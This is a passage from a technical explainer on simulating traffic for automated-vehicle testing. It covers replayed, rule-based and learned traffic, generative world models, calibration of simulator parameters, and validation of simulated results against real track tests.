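For example, suppose a recording shows two cars travelling at 10 m/s, one 12 m behind the other. At 2 s the leading driver brakes at 5 m/s² and stops after 10 m. The follower brakes equally hard one second later and stops 2 m behind the leading car. An engineer replays the scene with the leading car driven by a controller that notices the hazard sooner and brakes at 1 s, so the car stops 10 m short of where it did in the recording. The replayed follower still brakes at 3 s, as in the recording, and hits the stationary car at about 9 m/s. A real driver with the same one-second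 delay would have braked at 2 s and again stopped 2 m behind the leading car.

This false alarm penalises the controller for being careful. Waymo removes it by leaving rear-end collisions out of the score, but this also hides cases in which the controller brakes for no reason and a real driver behind could not have stopped. Replay can also make a controller look safer than it is. If a recorded driver slowed down to let the recorded car merge, the replayed driver slows down even when the tested car merges too abruptly for anyone to react.

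*ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) evaluated replayed traffic in 2,636 scenarios in which the tested car departs from the recording. The replayed traffic collided with the car in 83% of them. The researchers chose departures that would create conflicts, so the result shows that replay is unusable for the situations where interaction matters most, but not how often it fails in ordinary tests.

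### Rule-based drivers

A rule-based driver responds to the current situation. One widely used rule is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, developed to reproduce traffic jams on German motorways. It calculates a car's acceleration from its speed v, the gap s to the vehicle ahead and the speed Δv at which the gap is closing:

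dv/dt = a·[1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²],

s\* = s₀ + v·T + v·Δv/(2√(a·b)).

Here v₀ is the driver's preferred speed on an empty road, a is the maximum acceleration, b is a comfortable braking rate, s₀ is the gap at a standstill, and T is the preferred time gap to the car ahead. The desired gap, s\*, depends on a, b, s₀ and T. On an empty road the last term in the first equation vanishes and the car accelerates towards v₀. As the real gap shrinks below s\*, the braking grows with the square of the ratio of s\* to the real gap.

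This example uses v₀ = 14 m/s, a = 1.5 m/s², b = 2 m/s², s₀ = 2 m and T = 1.5 s. A driver doing 10 m/s, 12 m behind a car at the same speed, has a desired gap of 17 m and brakes at about 1.9 m/s² to widen the gap. If the car ahead is standing still, the desired gap rises to about 46 m and the formula gives a braking rate of about 21 m/s², which no ordinary car can achieve. Treiber and colleagues describe the model as collision-free, and explain that its drivers overreact in emergencies to bring the situation back under control. Unless the simulator caps the braking, a car following the tested car can brake impossibly hard, and tests will understate the danger of being hit from behind.

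The IDM also responds only to the vehicle ahead in its lane. Simulators can add separate rules for changing lanes, but junctions remain difficult. Peng and colleagues show IDM cars that stick to the centre of their lane and take the right of way without reacting to the tested car approaching from the side.

Some simulators combine replay with rules. *REINS* keeps cars on their recorded paths until they interact with the tested car within 50 m, then uses the IDM to control them. Compared with pure replay, this raised the collision rate from 6.1% to 6.9% for one planner and from 12.8% to 15.4% for the other, so reactive traffic does not always make a test easier.

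### Agents learned from recorded traffic

Learned agents get their behaviour from recordings of human drivers. One common design works like a language model. It has a vocabulary of perhaps 2,000 short motions, and a neural network predicts the probability of each one from the map and everyone's recent movements. The simulator draws a motion for each road user, moves them all, and repeats. Because the draws are random, the same starting point can lead to many futures.

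In the scenarios where log replay failed, the best learned agents caused about 0.14 collisions with the tested car per scenario, compared with 0.98 for log replay. Zhang and colleagues also found that agents generally reacted better when they updated their plans more than once a second.

The main public comparison of such agents is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. According to Waymo's *Sim Agents* page, entrants receive one second of recorded traffic and a map, and produce 32 versions of the next eight seconds. Because only one future happened, the scoring software estimates how probable the recorded behaviour would be, given the spread of the 32 simulated versions. It does this for features including speed, acceleration, distance to other objects, collisions, leaving the road and running red lights, then takes a weighted average of the results. Waymo is not running a formal competition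 in 2026, but according to its *Challenges* page, the leaderboards remain open.

*Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) reports a score of 0.3985 for agents that keep a constant velocity and 0.8330 for the recorded future itself, which are the two ends of the practical range. The best score in *AutoWorld* (Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart, 2026) is 0.7865, about nine-tenths of the way from the lower figure to the higher. At least five other methods score within 0.002 of that, including TrajTok, the 2025 winner, at 0.7852, and differences that small are a poor basis for choosing a simulator.

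A high score also doesn't guarantee that the simulated traffic will react well to the tested car. In the challenge, the entrant's software moves both the car and the traffic, so it can coordinate them. Zhang and colleagues found that three leading models had only about 0.01 collisions per scenario when they controlled both. The rate rose to the 0.14 above when the car instead followed a path supplied from outside the model and chosen to create conflicts. AutoWorld has the same problem to some degree. When an independent planner drove the tested car, the collision rate for the car and AutoWorld's agents was 10% to 13%, depending on the planner. The planner may have caused some of those collisions, but an engineer would have to work out which.

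Learned agents behave unrealistically partly because the recordings come from a single car, which cannot see everything. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driver who brakes for an obstacle outside the recording car's view. The data contain the braking but not its cause, so the agents learn to stop for no reason. In the paper's tests, leading learned agents produced a collision in 15% to 16% of scenes, compared with 5.2% in replays of the recordings. Wang and colleagues then trained a second network to steer the agents away from unreasonable actions. This cut one model's collision rate from 15.7% to 10.8%, but its realism score fell from 0.765 to 0.719. They argue that the score rewards similarity to the recording even where the recording is incomplete.

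Engineers may also want traffic that differs from the average, such as unusually aggressive drivers. Lu and colleagues built agents with adjustable settings for safety, speed, acceleration and staying on the road, with some loss of realism (0.7145). When they adjusted an early version to reduce speed, 76% of the agents barely moved, so engineers need to check what behaviour a setting produces.

The choice of simulated traffic can change which controller scores best. On a set of difficult scenarios, Peng and colleagues scored planners out of 100, first with IDM traffic and then with learned agents. PDM-Closed, a planner partly built on the IDM, fell from 75 to 67, while PlanTF, a neural network trained on human driving, rose from 60 to 73. The recorded human drives scored 69 among IDM cars and 86 among learned ones, which suggests that the IDM cars were causing some of the failures. However,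 the learned agents are also trained on human recordings, so they may favour planners that drive like the people recorded. *Driving is a Game* (2025) tests its planner with replayed, IDM and learned traffic in the same simulator, which at least shows whether a result depends on one type of traffic.

### Learned world models

A world model here is a neural network that predicts a car's next sensor readings from its earlier readings and the car's actions. The engineer supplies a starting scene, and the network generates the next moment. The controller responds, and the network generates the following moment from the car's new position. Engineers don't have to write equations for the light, the road surface or the other drivers, because the network has learned regularities in all of them from video.

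Waymo (2026) announced its own version, the Waymo World Model, in February. Its engineers started with Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind, and trained it further to generate lidar data as well as camera images. They can control the result in three ways:

- Driving inputs send the car along a different route from the recorded one, for example to find out whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding.
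- Scene layouts change the roads, the traffic signals and the behaviour of other road users.
- Written prompts change the weather or time of day, or create an entire scene.

The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would receive in the same place. A more efficient version handles longer scenes, which are harder because image quality tends to drift as a simulation goes on.

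The published evidence consists of demonstrations, including scenes with a tornado, an elephant, a flooded cul-de-sac and a truck facing the wrong way and blocking the road. In its announcement, Waymo describes the results as highly realistic but gives no accuracy figures, such as how closely the generated lidar matches real lidar or how often its driving software makes the same decision in a generated scene as in the real one.

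The strongest argument for world models is that they can produce events a fleet may never record. Genie 3 learned from a far wider range of video than any car company has, so it has some basis for generating an elephant on a road. World models can also generate views that recordings don't cover. Waymo reports that Gaussian splats break down visually when the simulated route strays too far from the recorded one, while its world model stays consistent.

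But the parts the model fills in are guesses. Waymo's demonstration video of light snow on the Golden Gate Bridge could test whether the software still recognises the lanes, but it does not measure tyre grip, and nothing in the training guarantees that a generated car slides the way a real one would. Similarly, a generated lidar image of an elephant may not match a real scan if the fleet has never scanned one. When the controller fails in such a scene, engineers cannot easily tell whether the fault is in the controller or in the generated world.

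Researchers can check generated scenes against recordings, but mostly when the scenes reproduce events that happened. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) runs a planner inside a world model and reports that the recorded human trajectory gets through all 90 test events without failing. This is good evidence that the simulation does not cause crashes along the recorded path, but its behaviour matters most when the planner leaves that path. In *ReactDrive* (2026), generated traffic responds to the tested car. When the car follows its recorded route, the researchers can compare each generated vehicle with the real one. When they change the route, they have no real traffic for comparison, so they measure whether the car went where they sent it, estimate how often it collided, and ask people which videos look better. A low collision rate is ambiguous because some route changes should end in a collision.

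### Matching the detail to the question

A simulator needs to be accurate about whatever could change the result of the test. Lambertenghi and colleagues compare a real camera image with a simulated one and point out differences in the overall appearance, the vehicle, the road markings and the other road users. They add that seeing a difference does not establish that it affects the car's behaviour or the verdict. Reasonable choices for different questions might look like this:

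| Question | Vehicle model | Sensing | Other actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the planner yield correctly at a junction? | Kinematic bicycle | Perfect perception, then an error model | Learned agents |
| Can the car stop for a pedestrian in rain? | Tyre forces and brake delay | Error model fitted to rain data | Pedestrian on a set path, follower that reacts |
| Does the software detect a pedestrian against low sun? | Recorded motion | Physical sensor model or neural reconstruction | Log replay |
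| Does the software notice an animal it has never met? | Simple model at low speed | Generative world model | Generated |

Simple arithmetic shows which details matter for the braking car. On a dry road with the pedestrian 12 m ahead, the basic formula predicts that the car stops 1.9 m short of the pedestrian. A wet road adds 2.9 m to the stopping distance, slow brakes add about 2 m and two missed frames add 2 m. Any one of these is enough to make the car hit the pedestrian, so the simulator has to represent all three. If the pedestrian is 20 m ahead, the car stops within about 17 m even with all three combined, so the basic formula is right to predict that it stops in time.

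Most scenarios are too complicated for this kind of calculation. Engineers can instead run a sample of them with both a simple and a detailed version of one component and count how often the result switches between pass and fail. If it switches only when the car barely passes or barely fails, they can use the simple version for most tests and the detailed one for those borderline cases.

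## Fitting the simulator to measured data

The models in a simulator need values for parameters such as the grip of the road, the delay before the brakes act and the gap a driver likes to keep. Calibration sets these parameters so that the simulator's output matches field data. Engineers choose which parameters to adjust, plan measurements to estimate them, decide how to score the mismatch, search for the values that minimise it, and report how uncertain those values are. The fit can go wrong even for the braking car, which has only two parameters.

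### Two explanations for one stop

An engineer triggers an emergency stop from 10 m/s on a test track and measures a stopping distance of 12.14 m. The formula d = v·t + v²/(2a), where v is the initial speed, t the delay before braking and a the deceleration, gives this distance for a delay of 0.5 s and a deceleration of 7 m/s² (5 m + 7.14 m), but also for 0.3 s and 5.47 m/s² (3 m + 9.14 m). Every pair of values on the curve t = 1.214 − 5/a fits equally well. Repeating the stop from the same speed would measure the total distance more precisely, but would not separate the effect of the delay from that of the braking.

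Either pair is adequate for simulating full stops from 10 m/s on that surface. For stops from 15 m/s, the first pair predicts a stopping distance of 23.6 m and the second 25.1 m. If a pedestrian is 24 m ahead, a car simulated with the first pair stops 0.4 m short, while one simulated with the second hits the pedestrian at about 3.4 m/s (12 km/h).

| Measurement | 0.5 s delay, 7 m/s² | 0.3 s delay, 5.47 m/s² |
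|---|---|---|
| Stopping distance from 10 m/s | 12.14 m | 12.14 m |
| Stopping distance from 15 m/s | 23.6 m | 25.1 m |
| Moment the car starts to slow | 0.5 s | 0.3 s |
| Time to stop from 10 m/s | 1.93 s | 2.13 s |

A second stop from 15 m/s would therefore distinguish between the two explanations. A recording of the car's speed during the first stop would too, because it shows directly when the car starts to slow and how quickly.

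Dividing the stopping formula by v shows why a second speed works:

d/v = t + v/(2a).

This is a straight line when plotted against v, with intercept t and slope 1/(2a). Measurements at one speed give only one point on the line, so determining t and a requires measurements at two different speeds.

### Choosing parameters and measurements

A simulator may have dozens of parameters, and fitting all of them at once can cause trade-offs like the one between delay and braking. *A simulation platform calibration method for automated vehicle evaluation* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents an automatic method for choosing which ones to fit. The method runs a small, balanced set of tests, similar to the pairwise sets used for scenarios, calculates the average accuracy at each value of each parameter, and keeps the parameters for which this average changes most. This saves a lot of computing, but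 averaging can hide a parameter that matters only in combination with another.

Each parameter also needs a measurement that responds to it. Gentle braking at 3 m/s² reveals almost nothing about the tyres' grip limit, because the car would behave the same on a dry road and a wet one. *muSync-GS* (2026) fits a braking model's 40 adjustable numbers in groups. It fits tyre stiffness to wheel slip, braking efficiency to speed and stopping distance on a flat road, and pitch response to the forward tilt of the body. The flat-road stops used for fitting all start from 60 km/h, and the researchers kept stops from other speeds to check the fit. The reference data come from CarSim, a detailed vehicle simulator, so the fit can show only that one simulator agrees with another.

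### Least squares

The usual measure of mismatch is the sum of squared differences between what the engineer measured and what the simulator predicts. If yᵢ is the measurement under conditions xᵢ, f(xᵢ, θ) is the simulator's output with parameters θ, and σᵢ is the typical measurement error, the engineer looks for the θ that minimises

S(θ) = Σ [(yᵢ − f(xᵢ, θ))/σᵢ]².

Dividing by σᵢ gives precise measurements more weight and removes the units, so errors in metres and in metres per second can be added. Engineers call the process system identification when the data are recordings of a system's inputs and responses over time, such as a car's brake command and speed every hundredth of a second. For most simulators, no formula gives the best θ, so an optimiser runs the simulator repeatedly and adjusts θ after each run. The optimiser can settle on a poor θ that is only better than nearby values,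 so it is worth starting the search from several places.

The fit also needs an error estimate. Suppose the stopping distance varies by about 0.2 m from one stop to the next, and the true delay and braking are 0.5 s and 7 m/s². One stop from 10 m/s and one from 15 m/s determine the delay to within about 0.07 s and the braking to within about 0.5 m/s² (one standard deviation). One stop each from 5 and 20 m/s would reduce these errors to about 0.05 s and 0.3 m/s², because points further apart determine the slope of a line more precisely.

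If the fitted delay is too long, the fitted braking is also too strong, and the two errors nearly cancel in the stopping distance from 10 m/s. Reporting the errors separately omits this link. For example, combining a delay one standard deviation longer than its best value with braking one standard deviation weaker gives a stopping distance of 13.3 m from 10 m/s, but the track test measured 12.14 ± 0.2 m. It is better to report a set of plausible pairs of delay and braking values and run the simulator with each pair.

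### Bayesian calibration

Bayesian calibration produces such a set directly. It starts with a prior, which expresses how plausible each value of θ was before the test, and multiplies it by the likelihood, the probability of getting the measured data if θ were correct. The result, after scaling so that the probabilities add up to one, is the posterior:

p(θ | y) ∝ p(y | θ)·p(θ).

If the measurement errors follow a normal distribution, the likelihood is proportional to exp(−S(θ)/2), so with a flat prior the most probable θ is the least-squares estimate. The posterior also gives high probability density to other values that fit nearly as well. With data from the single stop from 10 m/s, the posterior has a long ridge along the curve t = 1.214 − 5/a.

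Prior knowledge can narrow the plausible combinations of braking deceleration and delay. If earlier tyre tests put the deceleration at 7 ± 0.3 m/s², the engineer can estimate the delay from the single stop as 0.50 ± 0.04 s. But if those tests took place on a grippier surface and the track allows only 5.47 m/s², the engineer gets the same estimate and error range, and the estimate is wrong by 0.2 s.

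Software usually explores the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through the parameter values that spends more time where the posterior is higher. The walk may need thousands of simulator runs, which is a problem when each run is slow. Hu and colleagues estimate that simulating an hour of traffic with one automated car takes at least 21 minutes of computing, so a thousand such runs would take about 15 days. One remedy is an emulator, a statistical model trained on a limited number of runs to predict the simulator's output for other parameter values.

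### When no parameter values are right

Least squares and the simple Bayesian method both assume that some setting of the parameters would make the simulator correct. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, dropped this assumption by adding a term for the simulator's own error:

yᵢ = f(xᵢ, θ) + δ(xᵢ) + εᵢ.

Here f is the simulator's output, δ is the discrepancy between reality and the simulator with its best parameters, and ε is measurement noise. When a measurement is repeated under the same conditions, the noise changes but the discrepancy doesn't. The original version also multiplied f by an unknown scale factor. Sung and Tuo's *A review on computer model calibration* reports that most later researchers set this factor to 1.

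Nobody knows the shape of the discrepancy δ in advance, so Kennedy and O'Hagan gave it a Gaussian process prior, a probability distribution over curves in which nearby conditions tend to have similar discrepancies. They then estimated δ and the simulator parameters θ together from the data.

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*, used a deliberately simple example to show what happens without δ. A machine turns effort x into work y. The simulator assumes y = βx, where β is the machine's efficiency and has a true value of 0.65. The real machine loses some work to friction, so its output is 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x), which falls further below the straight line as x grows. O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, gives the results of fitting the straight line to measurements with x between 0.1 and 4:

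| Number of measurements | Estimate of β | Reported uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.562 | 0.029 |
| 31 | 0.570 | 0.017 |
| 91 | 0.571 | 0.012 |
| Unlimited | 0.565 | 0 |

More data make the estimate more certain but no more accurate. With 91 measurements, the true value is more than six standard deviations from the estimate. The estimate also depends on where the measurements are taken. With x between 2 and 6, it approaches 0.529 as the number of measurements grows.

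Adding δ makes the range of plausible β much wider, and the range no longer shrinks around a wrong value, though in O'Hagan's results it still excludes 0.65. Predictions within the range of the data become accurate and improve as data accumulate, but predictions beyond it do not, because measurements with x up to 4 carry little information about the discrepancy at x = 6.

The reason is that for any value of θ, some curve δ exactly makes up the difference between the simulator and reality, so even perfect data cannot separate θ from δ. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (Tuo and Wu, 2017) therefore describes the method as unstable for estimating parameters but more robust for predicting what the real system will do.

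Separating them takes knowledge from outside the data. For the machine, Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan could assume that friction causes no loss at zero effort and greater losses as effort rises. They recovered the true efficiency only with realistic assumptions of this kind. Nuclear TALENT's *The KOH and BOH frameworks*, a teaching text for physicists, gives a Gaussian process whose typical size grows with x, for models that become less reliable as x increases. An engineer could do the same for a braking model known to work best at low speed.

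The braking car has a similar problem. Suppose its software really takes 0.3 s to respond, the road allows a deceleration of 7 m/s², and the brakes take 0.4 s to build up to full force, as in the earlier example. The simple formula has no term for the build-up. Fitting it to stops from several speeds gives 7 m/s² and a delay of about 0.5 s, because the fitted delay includes half of the build-up time. The predicted stopping distances are right to within about 5 cm at all ordinary speeds, so comparing stopping distances alone would not reveal the error in the delay.

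Whether that matters depends on what the engineer wants to know. O'Hagan distinguishes tuning parameters, which only have to make the model fit, from physical parameters, whose true values are of interest. The 0.5 s delay works well as a tuning parameter for full emergency stops. But an engineer who took it as the software's response time would expect instant software to shorten a stop from 10 m/s by 5 m, when it could shorten it by at most 3 m. A model with this delay would also misrepresent brief taps on the brakes, which may end before the force has built up. A recording of the car's speed would show the car starting to slow at 0.3 s and reaching full braking at 0.7 s, and the engineer could then add the build-up to the model.

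### Simulators without a usable likelihood

Bayesian calibration needs the likelihood, and for many simulators nobody can calculate it. In a traffic simulation with random driver behaviour, countless combinations of hidden random choices can produce the same recorded movements, and the likelihood is the total probability of all of them. Simulation-based inference only requires running the simulator, which is still easy. The oldest version, approximate Bayesian computation, draws parameters from the prior, runs the simulator and keeps the parameters whose output is close to the data. It rejects most runs when there are many parameters or the data are detailed.

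A newer approach trains a neural network to go from data to parameters. *Active Simulation-Based Inference for Scalable Car-Following Model Calibration* (Kong, Zhang and Sun, 2026) applies it to the Intelligent Driver Model, the car-following rule described earlier, with a random term added to the acceleration. Each training run draws a set of driver parameters and simulates a car following a leader whose movements come from the HighD motorway recordings. From the first 4,000 runs, the network learns roughly which parameters tend to produce which behaviour. Up to ten further rounds of 2,000 runs concentrate on cases where its estimates are uncertain. The trained network can then take 15 seconds of a real driver's movements and produce a posterior for that driver's parameters almost at once, without a new search.

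Kong and colleagues tested the method on drivers whose recordings they had not used for training, predicting ten seconds at a time. A standard Bayesian fit with one set of parameters for all drivers had a typical error of 3.96 m in the gap to the car ahead and 1.04 m/s in speed. Their method, which uses a neural network and gives each driver separate parameters, reduced these errors to 2.46 m and 0.63 m/s. Much of the gain may come from treating drivers individually rather than from the neural network. They did not run the conventional method separately for each driver because it requires too much computation, and the main argument for their method is that it requires less.

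The gap error also depended on the form of the random term. It was 2.63 m when the random errors were independent from one moment to the next. The 2.46 m result came from errors that persist for a while, as they would if a driver were distracted for several seconds. The random term serves a similar purpose to δ, but it does not remove the problem of a wrong model, because the network learns only from simulated drivers. If a real driver does something that no setting of the simulator produces, the network still returns a posterior, which may be narrow and wrong.

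### Fitting traffic to recorded trajectories

Calibrating a traffic simulation raises the delay-and-braking problem on a larger scale. If simulated traffic is less congested than the real road, there may be too few cars, or the drivers may be following each other too closely. *The Calibration Illusion in Traffic Microsimulation* (Hickert, Samaei and colleagues, 2026) warns that an error in the number of cars can hide an error in driver behavior, and vice versa. It recommends fitting the number of cars, car-following and lane changes together.

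The data may also contain no trace of the behaviour that matters most. When a driver follows another car at a steady speed and gap, the acceleration is zero and so is the difference in speed. The Intelligent Driver Model then reduces to

(s₀ + v·T)/s = √(1 − (v/v₀)⁴),

in which the maximum acceleration a and the comfortable braking rate b have both disappeared. Hours of smooth motorway driving could fit the preferred gap well while leaving these two parameters at whatever value the engineer started with. Only drivers who speed up, slow down or close in on another car reveal them, and those are the moments that lead to near-misses.

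The distance between each simulated car and its recorded counterpart at every moment is an obvious but fragile score for traffic simulations. *FLAT* (2026), which deals with ten driver parameters in the traffic simulator SUMO, explains that changing only the random seed changes when cars arrive and how they interact, so a realistic simulation can score badly because a driver braked two seconds later than in the recording. Average speed across the network is more stable, but *FLAT* finds it a misleading target too.

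Two simulations can have the same average traffic measurements but different crash outcomes. For example, every car in both simulations might travel at 20 m/s, with all drivers keeping a 30 m gap in the first, and half keeping 10 m and half 50 m in the second. The average speed, average gap and number of cars passing per hour are identical. If a leading car makes an emergency stop and the driver behind brakes equally hard one second later, the follower covers an extra 20 m. Every follower in the first simulation would stop with 10 m to spare, but those with 10 m gaps in the second would crash.

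Matching the whole distribution of gaps would expose this difference. *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes such a fit, using distributions of speeds and headways (the spacing between successive vehicles) taken from drone video of a junction. But a simulator can match each distribution separately and still get the combinations wrong. A 10 m gap is much more dangerous when it is closing at 5 m/s than when the car ahead is pulling away, so for near-misses the simulator also has to reproduce how often small gaps and high closing speeds occur together.

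Hu and colleagues fitted the traffic simulator VISSIM to 30 minutes of data from an automated car on 10.15 km of expressway in Changchun, China. They first adjusted the number of cars entering the road to match average speed and density. Then they adjusted driver behaviour to match the average headway, the average space drivers accepted when changing lanes, and the number of times another car cut in. These three targets cover interactions far better than speed alone, but two of them are averages, so a minority of tailgaters could go unnoticed.

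Hickert and colleagues compared several fitting methods on one small problem, a 1.3 km stretch of road with a slip road, carrying 400 vehicles over eight minutes. The "measured" data came from a simulation, so a perfect fit was possible in principle. They scored the results on vehicle counts, on speeds along the road, and on how far the simulated distribution of headways was from the target. Lower is better for all three:

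| Method | Count error | Speed error | Headway error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUMO's default driver settings | 5.1 | 39.8% | 30.7 |
| Genetic algorithm | 4.4 | 9.6% | 23.4 |
| Random perturbation (SPSA) | 3.6 | 18.1% | 23.5 |
| Simulation-in-the-loop search | 3.7 | 5.2% | 18.1 |

The best method cut the speed error by 87% but the headway error by only 41%. The spacing between cars, which matters more for collisions, was still well off, and a check of speeds alone would have missed this. The ranking of methods also depends on which error is measured. SPSA, which the researchers had tuned to match vehicle counts, did best on counts but had more than three times the speed error of the simulation-in-the-loop search.

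Simulators are harder to fit to traffic on real roads. *Automatic Calibration of Mesoscopic Traffic Simulation Using Vehicle Trajectory Data* (2025) fits a simulator to vehicle trajectories from a road network in Birmingham. The typical error in trip duration was about 100 seconds, compared with 174 and 197 seconds for two simpler methods. That may be accurate enough for planning roads, but trip durations give little information about how closely cars follow each other. On four miles of the I-24 motorway in Tennessee, none of the methods that Hickert and colleagues tested reliably reproduced stop-and-go waves, in which drivers repeatedly brake and speed up again. In some runs the waves vanished. A controller tested in that simulated traffic would face fewer sudden slowdowns than real drivers do on the same road.

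Hickert and colleagues also found that supposedly automatic calibration depends on many manual choices that researchers seldom publish, such as the range of each parameter, the simulator's time step and how long traffic runs before measurement begins. Changing such a setting by 10% could more than double the error in simulated speeds. Two teams using the same data and the same named method can therefore produce quite different traffic, and readers couldn't tell why from the fitted driver parameters alone.

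## Checking whether the simulator predicts real behaviour

Engineers validate a calibrated simulator by comparing it with real measurements they held back from calibration. They can check separately whether the simulated signals, such as speeds and camera images, match the measured ones, whether the controller behaves the same way in simulation and in reality, and whether it gets the same pass or fail result in both.

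A simulator can match reality in its signals, the car's behaviour or the test verdict without matching it in all three. In their mapping of research on the reality gap, Lambertenghi and colleagues describe a causal chain in which an error in a signal may change the car's behaviour, which may then change the verdict. More realistic images can leave the driving unchanged, and a small timing error can change the verdict for a car that barely stops in time.

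A fair comparison needs the same software, scenario and pass criterion in the simulator and on the track. Track tests rarely go exactly to plan. The car may arrive at 10.2 m/s instead of 10, or the dummy pedestrian may start moving a little late. Engineers should run the simulation with the conditions they measured on the track before comparing results, or they will mistake differences in test conditions for errors in the simulator.

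### Comparing the signals

Validation is most useful under conditions that calibration left out. In the 2025 model-car experiments described earlier, Lambertenghi and colleagues sent identical steering commands to the real car and its simulated copy. The simulated turning radius was 0.16 m too small in right turns, where the real radius was 1.14 m, and 0.81 m too small in left turns, where the real radius was 1.79 m. The real car turned more sharply to the right than to the left, and the researchers suspect that the simulator's calibration relied on right turns.

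Even a careful track test gives slightly different results each time, so engineers compare distributions rather than single numbers. Let F_sim(y) be the share of simulated runs with a result of y or less, and F_real(y) the same share for real runs. The area metric is

A = ∫ |F_sim(y) − F_real(y)| dy.

The metric is the area between the two curves and has the same units as y. When both sets have the same number of runs, you can calculate it by sorting each set from smallest to largest, pairing the values in order, and averaging the absolute differences.

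Suppose a car stops in 12 m in each of four simulated runs, but in 11, 11.5, 12.5 and 13 m in four real ones. Both sets average 12 m, so comparing the averages shows no error. The area metric gives (1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1)/4 = 0.75 m. If a pedestrian stands 12.4 m away, the car hits them in two of the four real runs but in none of the simulated ones.

The metric treats optimistic and pessimistic errors alike, so it helps to split the area into one part for each. *Model Validation and Scenario Selection for Virtual-Based Homologation of Automated Vehicles* (Riedmaier, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) does this for a lane-keeping assistant. The researchers drove a real car through curves on two German roads at 17 combinations of speed and sideways acceleration, repeated each at least twice, and recorded how close the car came to the lane marking. They then did the same in a simulation that included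 some physical hardware. The dangerous part of the area, where the real car came closer to the line than the simulated one, was zero in most scenarios and never exceeded 0.04 m. The other part was mostly between 0.1 and 0.3 m, so the simulator generally underestimated the car's distance from the line.

Comparing several signals at once can expose a fault in the simulator's physics. Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026), in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, studied the J-turn, in which a car reverses at speed, spins through 180° and carries on forwards in the direction it was already travelling. They compared two J-turns by a real Mini Cooper with the successful simulated ones:

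| Measurement | Real run 1 | Real run 2 | Simulated average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of heading | 179.3° | 170.7° | 181.6° |
| Peak sideways acceleration (m/s²) | 1.55 | 4.88 | 17.03 |
| Peak roll | 2.63° | 1.94° | 0.25° |

The simulated cars generally moved faster, which explains some of the difference in acceleration. But 17 m/s² is about twice what ordinary tyres can produce. A car that corners harder should also lean more, yet the simulated car leaned only about a tenth as much as the real one. The researchers suspect the simulated suspension is too stiff.

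The close match in heading is weaker evidence of the simulator's accuracy than it seems, because the controller stops the spin when the car reaches a set heading. This feedback pushes the real and simulated cars towards the same final angle even if the forces on them differ.

### Comparing the behaviour

Feedback can also enlarge an error. If a simulated camera image makes the controller steer slightly too far left, the next image shows the road from further left, and the simulated run drifts away from the real one. Engineers therefore also compare whole closed-loop runs in simulation with real ones.

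Lambertenghi and colleagues measured the difference between paths with the Fréchet distance. If two people walk along the two paths, each free to change speed but not to turn back, the Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest rope that could join them for the whole walk. The table lists these distances and the number of failed runs for the neural network that steered from camera images and for the planner that used a depth sensor. The mixed-reality runs used the real car and real sensor data, with virtual objects added.

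| Controller and layout | Real failures | Simulated failures | Simulated path difference | Mixed-reality failures | Mixed-reality path difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, easy layout | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.53 m | 0 of 5 | 0.27 m |
| Network, hard layout | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3.25 m | 0 of 5 | 0.30 m |
| Network, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3.73 m | 3 of 3 | 0.40 m |
| Planner, easy layout | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.31 m | 0 of 5 | 0.19 m |
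| Planner, hard layout | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 1.37 m | 4 of 8 | 0.84 m |
| Planner, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0.37 m | 0 of 3 | 0.15 m |

The real car and the fully simulated one had similar failure totals, at 7 and 5 of 29 runs, but no row had failures from both. Mixed reality reproduced the real car's number of failures in every row.

In this table, the number of failures changed only when the paths differed by more than a metre. That threshold may not apply to other cars or tracks. The relationship is also partly circular, because a car that leaves the lane necessarily follows a different path.

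The experiments also help to show which errors mattered. The vehicle-in-the-loop tests used a real car, so its movements were almost exactly right, but the network still saw artificial images and failed all five runs on the hard layout. On a similarity scale where identical images score 1, the simulated images of obstacles scored 0.21 against the real ones, and the mixed-reality images scored 0.93. Giving the planner the true positions of the obstacles, which had removed its real-world failures, also cut its path difference on the hard layout from 1.37 m to 0.25 m.

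### Comparing the verdicts

To compare verdicts, engineers run the same scenarios in both settings and count the four possible outcomes. Here is a made-up example with 100 pairs:

| | Passes in reality | Fails in reality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes in simulation | 80 | 4 | 84 |
| Fails in simulation | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The verdicts agree in 86% of pairs, but a program that always printed "pass" would agree in 90%. When failures are rare, the agreement rate depends mostly on how often the car passes.

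The two kinds of error are more informative. The simulation missed 4 of the 10 real failures, which is false confidence, and 10 of its 16 failures were false alarms. Comparing only the totals would hide the missed failures, because the car fails more often in simulation (16%) than in reality (10%), which makes the simulator seem cautious.

That 40% is very uncertain because it comes from only ten failures. The exact 95% confidence interval for the share of failures the simulator misses runs from 12% to 74%. Narrowing it to about ten percentage points either side would take about 90 real failures, or about 900 paired runs if the car fails in 10% of scenarios.

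Engineers can collect failures faster by choosing scenarios in which the car barely passes or barely fails, but the resulting percentages apply only to scenarios chosen that way. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for shared sets of paired runs, with the full table included and routine scenarios kept separate from borderline ones.

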